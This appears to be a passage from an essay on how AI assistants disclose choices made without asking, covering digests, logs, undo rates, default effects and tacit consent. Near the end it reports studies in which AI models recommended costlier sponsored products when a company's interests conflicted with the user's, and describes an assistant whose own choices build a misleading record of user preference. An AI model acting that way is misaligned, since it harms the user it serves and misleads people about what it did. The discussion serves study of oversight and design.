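Showing the user a random sample can help with choices the assistant doesn't report. Suppose an assistant makes 200 such choices a week, and the user would object to 4 percent of them. If ordinary software, rather than the assistant, picks ten at random each week to show the user, the chance that at least one is objectionable is about 34 percent, rising to about 80 percent over four weeks. At 3 seconds per choice, reviewing the sample takes half a minute a week, though the user still has to recognize a bad choice when they see one.

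### Ways to say less

A digest spreads the effort of reading over many choices, but it doesn't make trivial ones worth reporting. Suppose an assistant makes 30 choices in a week, each with a 1 percent chance of an error, and undoing an error saves the user 30 seconds. If the digest raises the chance that the user notices an error by 60 percentage points, it saves 5.4 seconds on average, so it should take less time than that to read. The user could just about read one line, such as "Archived 212 sale notices from shops; nothing from new senders", but not a list of all 30 choices.

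In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) discuss assistants that work in the background while the user concentrates on something else. They note that grouping requests reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent request.

Jin and colleagues also want users to be able to check a task's state at a glance without rereading a conversation. In their desktop prototype, each active task appears as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds without activity. They haven't tested the design with users. For the email errand, a label reading "Invitation to Dana at 3:15" would let the user check the time without receiving a message about it.

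Such a record can include decisions to do nothing. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that decides for itself when to join in. Before they saw its log, some of the 16 participants couldn't tell whether SpotMe had chosen to stay silent or simply hadn't acted yet. Afterwards, all 16 agreed to some degree that seeing these decisions had helped them understand SpotMe, with an average rating of 6.44 out of 7. One wanted to be able to tell it "Don't stay silent next time." The participants saw the log as part of a study, so the rating doesn't show that people would open it on their own. But it could still be useful for a mailbox assistant to list the choices it decided not to report and let the user mark any they would have wanted to hear about.

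For choices that follow a pattern, the assistant can announce a standing rule once: "From now on I'll archive sale notices from shops each evening. I won't mention it again unless I change the rule." The user can then consider the rule carefully instead of skimming its results every day. The announcement should link to the log and to a way of changing the rule. The user might forget the rule after a few months, so an occasional reminder is still worthwhile. The assistant also must not apply the rule to a new kind of message, such as a shop's product recall.

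People differ in how much they want to hear. *Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!* (2026) tested notifications in a mixed-reality headset, which adds digital images to the wearer's view. Participants preferred a system that placed messages according to urgency to one that showed them all in the center, even though the system sometimes misjudged the urgency. But one participant preferred to review every message for fear of missing an urgent one. A message in a headset can block much more of a person's view than one on a phone, so sorting may help less elsewhere.

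Users could therefore set their own threshold, the smallest expected saving, e × (n₁ − n₀) × L, that justifies a notice. The saving is 17.1 seconds for the time of Dana's call and about 0.2 seconds for the trivial choice. A busy user might set the threshold at 10 seconds, and a cautious one might set it at zero to see everything. Few people could choose a number sensibly, and the assistant's estimates may be wrong, so a settings page should offer plain categories instead: "anything other people can see", "anything I can't undo after today", or "only mistakes".

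The assistant can also learn the threshold from notices the user dismisses, but a dismissal is as ambiguous as a correction, since the user may just be in a meeting. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares what AI companions and assistants do when a user declines a message they didn't ask for. Some wait and try again, some permanently change what they suggest, and some record the refusal in a note the user may never see. A mailbox assistant could avoid guessing by offering a choice between "Not now" and "Stop telling me about sale notices".

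### Six choices from the email errand

The table sorts six of the assistant's choices for a user who has not set their own threshold. The log records all six, whatever else the assistant does.

| Choice | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invite Dana for Thursday at ten, an hour from now | Tell now | The user can change the time privately only until the invitation goes out |
| Return an airline's message to the inbox after archiving it as an advertisement | Tell now | The user may have a flight to catch, and the assistant already knows that it made a mistake |
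| Archive each day's sale notices under a rule the user has seen | Digest | Single errors cost little, and one line a week can reveal a bad rule |
| Archive a newsletter that the user hasn't opened for six months | Digest, by name | The user may still want it and is unlikely to notice that it has gone |
| Sort the messages oldest first | Log only | The order makes no difference to the result |
| Unsubscribe from 30 newsletters | Ask | The companies receive a signal that the user can't recall, and signing up again takes work |

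The unopened newsletter is the least certain of these cases. A weekly digest is soon enough if the newsletter is about gardening. But if it comes from a child's school, an issue might announce a Wednesday closure, and a Friday digest would be too late. The assistant can't always tell whether a newsletter matters from the fact that nobody opens it, because some people read only the subject line. When in doubt, it can leave the newsletter in the inbox and mention it in the digest as a candidate for archiving.

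## Does leaving a choice in place mean the user agreed to it?

A week after the email errand, the user hasn't pressed undo. The call with Dana took place on Thursday at ten, and the 400 messages are still in the archive. The user may have liked both choices, never read the notice, or disliked the time but not enough to write to Dana about it. The assistant's records look the same in each case.

### What an undo rate can't show

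Developers can easily count how often users reverse an assistant's choices, and a low rate looks like good news. But users reverse a bad choice only if they notice it and think the change is worth the trouble. If every reversal corrects a real error, then:

undo rate = error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reversed

Two invented assistants, each making 1,000 choices, can therefore have the same undo rate even if one makes ten times as many errors:

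| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the user would have rejected | 20 (2 percent) | 200 (20 percent) |
| Of these, errors the user notices | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, errors the user reverses | 20 | 20 |
| Undo rate | 2 percent | 2 percent |

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a million choices would still give 2 percent for both. The undo rate sets only a minimum for the error rate, and a rough one, since users sometimes reverse a good choice when their plans change. It can also mislead a developer who compares two versions of a product, because a redesign that makes notices harder to see will lower the undo rate just as better choices would.

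Users sometimes correct the assistant without using its undo button, for example by dragging the call to Friday in the calendar, or by searching the archive for a newsletter and moving it back. Developers should count these corrections too, which helps a little, but the count will still leave out every error that the user didn't notice or decided to put up with.

### Why people keep what they are given

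Psychologists and economists have studied a similar problem for decades with defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared having to opt out of an option with having to opt in. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, and by about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no outcome.

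That means that, on average, at least 27 people in 100 would have kept whichever option they were given. For those people, keeping the default doesn't reveal which option they would have picked.

Organ donation shows how much the result of a default can differ from what people say they want. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar report in *Managing Defaults* that 85 percent of people in the United States say they want to be donors, but only 28 percent are registered. People there generally have to opt in. Saying yes in a survey is easier than registering, so some of the 85 percent may be less committed than their answers suggest. Still, nobody could tell from the register alone how many people say they want to donate.

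Jachimowicz and colleagues examined three explanations for why people keep defaults. People may take the default as a recommendation (endorsement), see it as something they would lose by switching (endowment), or find it easier to do nothing (ease). Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each of these. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment was stronger. Ease made no clear difference, but the researchers urge caution about this result because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to switch.

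All three explanations could apply to the call with Dana. The user chose the assistant for its help, the call is already in the calendar, and keeping it takes no effort. Default effects were also stronger in consumer decisions, which resemble many of an assistant's errands. But the results varied widely, with ten of the 58 studies showing no clear effect and two showing the opposite effect. The search for studies also ended in May 2017, before assistants of this kind existed, so the average is a poor guide to how often users will keep an assistant's choices.

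The time people have to decide may also matter. *The Limits of Defaults*, which reports four experiments and a meta-analysis, found that defaults had little or no advantage when people had longer to decide. If an assistant gives its user an hour to object, leaving the choice in place may therefore be better evidence of agreement, provided the user spends some of that hour thinking about it.

### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

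When an assistant tells the user about a choice, the user knows that somebody else made it. Several experiments have told people about a default and its likely influence to test whether this kind of disclosure solves the problem.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment closest to act-then-disclose. Volunteers filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want near death. The researchers had already ticked answers on the form, selected at random either to prolong life or to minimize discomfort. They told some participants about this beforehand and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing ticked.

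| When participants answered | Chose comfort, with comfort as the default | Chose comfort, with prolonging life as the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they knew about the default | 46.9 percent | 30.2 percent | 17 points |
| After a warning | 50.7 percent | 41.2 percent | 10 points |
| Second time, after learning about the default | 47.3 percent | 36.3 percent | 11 points |

About two thirds of the gap remained even though participants knew that the first answers had been ticked at random and they had to fill in a blank form whatever they chose. An assistant's user rarely gets such a good chance to reconsider. Some participants may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent, but a user who keeps a call at ten might do so for the same reason.

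The default had no effect on answers to one question, which asked for the person's overall goal. More than three quarters chose comfort whatever the default was. The participants were highly educated and probably had firm views on this. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) did find an effect on overall goals among seriously ill patients completing real directives. If defaults have the most influence where preferences are weak, they should strongly influence the small choices an assistant makes, although errors in those choices also do less harm.

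*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) found no sign that disclosure weakened defaults. In one experiment, the researchers offered people free hot chocolate on a university campus. Without disclosure, everyone took whipped cream when it was the default, and 6 percent took it when it wasn't. With a sign explaining the default and its purpose, the figures were 90 and 2 percent. The same pattern held for sharing personal data, signing up for extra paid surveys and choosing features for an imaginary apartment.

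Participants did notice the disclosures. They rated a landlord's conduct as more ethical when he explained the default's influence before they chose than when he explained it afterwards (4.98 versus 4.42 out of 7), and they were more willing to deal with him again. With act-then-disclose, the assistant always tells the user afterwards, so it may get the less favorable reaction, though people might judge a helpful assistant more kindly than a landlord trying to steer them.

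Real money didn't change the result much. Bruns (2019), in *Environmental Policy*, describes a study, first published with four colleagues in 2018, in which 498 students received €10 each and could donate some of it to climate protection. The average gift was €1.82 without a default and €2.95 with a default of €8. When the researchers also disclosed the default's possible influence, its purpose or both, the average was between €2.85 and €3.04. Only about 40 students saw each of the two messages that mentioned the purpose, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. *Transparent by choice* reports that disclosing a digital default increases compliance with it.

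In Bruns's experiment, only 12 percent of students with the plain default gave exactly €8, but the share who gave anything rose from 52 to 71 percent. The default apparently influenced some people who didn't accept it. Similarly, a user who moves a call from ten to half past ten has rejected the assistant's choice, but might have picked three in the afternoon starting from an empty calendar.

### Satisfaction with a choice that is still open

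People may keep a choice they aren't happy with, and being able to change it may even make them less happy. In Gilbert and Ebert's *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), photography students who could change their minds about which prints to keep liked their prints less than students who couldn't. The students hadn't expected the option to matter. In a later part of the research, most participants still wanted the chance to change their minds.

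A 2013 follow-up, *Reversible decisions*, took the effect as established and used three studies to look for its cause. As its subtitle suggests, people who can still switch find the rejected option more attractive and the chosen one less so. It adds some support for the effect but doesn't directly replicate the photography experiment.

This is a weak reason for an assistant to limit undo. The students had picked their own prints and had probably begun to talk themselves into liking them. A user may not do the same for a time that the assistant picked. A slight loss of satisfaction also matters less than being stuck with a call during the school run. The finding is a better reason not to keep asking the user whether they are still happy with Thursday.

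People may also keep a choice because they expect to blame themselves if the new one turns out worse. In *Revisions and Regret*, Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen (2013) start from the finding that people strongly resist changing their minds, and suggest that people may regret a decision more if they changed it. A user who thinks Friday would probably be better might therefore leave the call on Thursday, because they would blame themselves if Friday went badly.

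### Silence and delegation

Silence can count as agreement. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons thinks they have all consented, because they know what the chairman proposes and that he will take their silence as a yes, they have time to object, and objecting is easy.

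If an assistant has to meet those conditions, the user will have agreed to very few of its choices. The user would need to read every notice in time and be able to reverse every choice easily, which would require much of the effort the assistant was supposed to save.

On another view, the user agreed when they assigned the task. Somebody who asks the assistant to arrange a call with Dana this week accepts that it will pick a time, and needn't approve the time as well. OpenAI's scope of autonomy works this way. The law on human agents also separates this earlier agreement from later acceptance. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has actual authority to act if they reasonably believe, based on what the person they represent has said or done, that the person wants them to. If the agent lacked that authority, the person can still ratify the act by accepting it afterwards. Failing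 to object can sometimes ratify an act, but generally not if the person didn't know the important facts.

Here is how both views apply to four possible choices in the email errand:

| Choice | Did the request cover it? | Does silence show agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Thursday at ten, and report it an hour before inviting Dana | Yes | Yes, if the user read the notice before the invitation went out |
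| Archive 400 sale notices, and report the total | Yes | Only to archiving sale notices in general |
| Archive the newsletter the user reads every Friday, and mention it only in the log | No | No, because the user doesn't know |
| Unsubscribe from 30 newsletters, and report it | No | No, because signing up again takes work |

Delegation is the better justification for the first two choices, because it doesn't depend on whether the user looked at their phone by 3:15. A user who delegated the choice has no strong complaint about getting a call at ten, but they may not like calls at ten. An assistant can therefore be entitled to make a choice and still have no evidence that the user wanted what it chose.

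Delegation also has limits. An assistant could read "manage my email" broadly enough to cover almost anything, so the user's words can't always settle what they authorized. And because the user delegated the choice for their own benefit, a request to book a room doesn't permit the assistant to favor a company that pays its developer.

### Small choices that lean one way

Suppose the user rents a room once a week to meet clients. Two companies offer equally good rooms, but one charges $2 more. Over 50 weeks, the assistant picks the more expensive one 35 times. Each choice falls within the request, and few people would spend 30 seconds changing a booking to save $2. So the undo rate may be close to zero, even though the user loses $70 over the year and a million such users lose $70 million.

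No one has to intend a lean like this. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents buy from a mock online shop while randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favored products in the top row, but they favored different columns. They also differed in which products they chose most often, and demand sometimes concentrated on a few products. A user who switched models could therefore end up with different brands even though their own preferences hadn't changed.

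*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. All the models tested strongly favored the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Newer models may have different biases, but a user who sees one reasonable purchase at a time can't detect them.

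The evidence on sponsored products is mixed. In the mock shop, a "sponsored" label made agents less likely to buy a product, while an endorsement from the shop made them more likely to. But the label came from the shop, and the agents had no reason to please the advertiser. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose instructions gave them such a reason. When the company's interests conflicted with the user's, most of the models put the company first in many cases, for example by recommending a sponsored product that cost nearly twice as much.

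A provider with an interest in the outcome can also influence how often users reverse it. In the United States, banks need a customer's consent before they charge overdraft fees on certain card payments, so the default is no coverage. Willis shows in *When Nudges Fail* that banks could undermine each of the mechanisms that might otherwise have kept customers in that default. Willis (2014) expects a similar imbalance in online privacy, where a default that allows tracking is likely to be too hard to leave and one that forbids it too easy to leave. An assistant's developer likewise decides how prominent the notice is and how many steps undo takes. If the developer reports that only 2 percent of users reverse its sponsored choices, the low rate may reflect the design of the notice and undo button more than users' agreement with the choices.

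### Learning from choices the user left alone

An assistant that treats silence as approval will also learn the wrong preferences. Say it doesn't know whether the user prefers morning or afternoon calls and considers both equally likely. It books a morning call, and the user leaves it alone. Suppose that people who prefer mornings reverse 1 percent of morning calls, and people who prefer afternoons reverse 10 percent, because moving a call is a nuisance. The probability that this user prefers afternoons is then:

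0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 48 percent

The assistant has learned almost nothing. But if it wrongly assumes that people who prefer afternoons would reverse 90 percent of morning calls, it gets a very different answer:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99) = 9 percent

After the user leaves three morning calls in place, the mistaken assistant puts the probability that the user dislikes morning calls at 0.1 percent, when it should still be about 43 percent. A single reversal would raise the correct figure from 50 to 91 percent. Under these assumptions, one undo is much stronger evidence than several calls left in place, although the user may have undone the call for some other reason.

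The assistant's later choices then reinforce the error. Once the assistant is confident that the user likes mornings, it stops offering afternoons, so the user has no chance to show a preference for them. It may also stop explaining why it chose a time, because it now considers the choice obvious, and the user then notices and reverses fewer bad times. After a few months, the assistant can truthfully say, "I chose ten because most of your calls are in the morning," even though it created that pattern.

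Recommendation systems have the same problem when they learn from what people clicked after earlier recommendations. In simulations, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) found that this made users' behavior more alike without making the recommendations more useful.

A partial fix is to record how each choice came about. The user may have made it, approved it when asked, left it alone after opening the notice, or left it alone without opening the notice. An assistant can learn a good deal from the choices the user made and something from those they approved, but it should give almost no weight to those they left alone without opening the notice. It also must not count its own past choices as the user's habits.

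### Finding out what the user wants

When a choice keeps coming up, the simplest remedy is for the assistant to ask about it once. If a question takes 20 seconds to answer and settles the time of 50 calls, it takes less than half a second per call. The question is better worded as "Do you prefer calls in the morning or the afternoon, and why?" than as "I've been booking your calls in the morning. Is that all right?", which presents mornings as the default and invites a yes.

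Steffel and colleagues tested a question much like the second one. In their apartment experiment, participants who had read a disclosure chose 4.4 more upgrades, out of 14, when the upgrades were included by default than when they weren't. Among participants who also noted why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each feature, the difference was only 2.4. Making people take at least a minute before choosing didn't shrink the difference. But this was a mild test of extra time, since they spent only about half a minute longer on the task than everyone else.

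In a further experiment, Steffel and colleagues asked some people for their reasons before they chose and others only afterwards. The default's effect was 2.0 upgrades in the first group and 3.5 in the second. An assistant should therefore ask before it shows the user what it would choose. Asking first did not remove the whole effect, though, and an answer about calls in general may not fit a call with somebody in another time zone.

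Developers can estimate the error rate that undo data can't show by occasionally asking users about randomly picked choices. If they ask about 100 of each assistant's choices, they should expect about two objections for Assistant A and 20 for Assistant B, a difference large enough that random variation would rarely obscure it. Here too, the question should not show which option the assistant chose. For example, the user could see Thursday at ten and Friday at three side by side and pick one. The estimate will still be rough, because users who ignore the questions may differ from those who answer, and some answers will be careless.

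Some choices keep having effects long after the user has forgotten them. Microsoft's *Remind of consequences of a past action and ask for reconfirmation* advises designers to tell users about the current effects of a past action and let them keep or undo it. The reminder should appear when the user does something the old action affects, or when the system acts because of it, and should be more prominent when the consequences are more serious. Microsoft wrote this for the user's own past actions, including unintentional feedback, but it suits an assistant's choices at least as well, since the user is even less likely to remember those.

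For example, a user who searches for a garden club newsletter might see: "These have gone straight to the archive since March because of a rule I made. Keep the rule or stop it?" The user is already thinking about the newsletter, so the question makes sense and takes little time to answer. The same question at another time would interrupt the user, and Microsoft warns against asking too often or at irrelevant moments. If Gilbert and Ebert are right, repeated reminders could also make users less content with choices that were fine. A click on "Keep" is only slightly better evidence of agreement than silence if the user would have clicked whichever button was easier.

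None of these questions would reliably reveal the $2 difference in room prices, because a user who looks at any one booking may honestly say that it was fine. The assistant would need to report a total, such as "This year I booked 50 rooms, 35 of them with the same company. Those 35 cost $70 more than equally suitable rooms elsewhere." If the assistant had chosen between the two companies by tossing a coin, the more expensive one would have received 35 or more bookings only about 0.3 percent of the time. The total doesn't prove bias, since the assistant may have had a good reason, such as a shorter walk for the clients, but it gives the user a reason to ask why the assistant chose that company so often.

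A provider that earns money when its assistant favors certain options has little reason to publish how much extra users pay in total as a result, or may choose a comparison that makes the figure look better. Users should be able to export the assistant's purchases, with the prices of the options it passed over, so that someone else can calculate the total.
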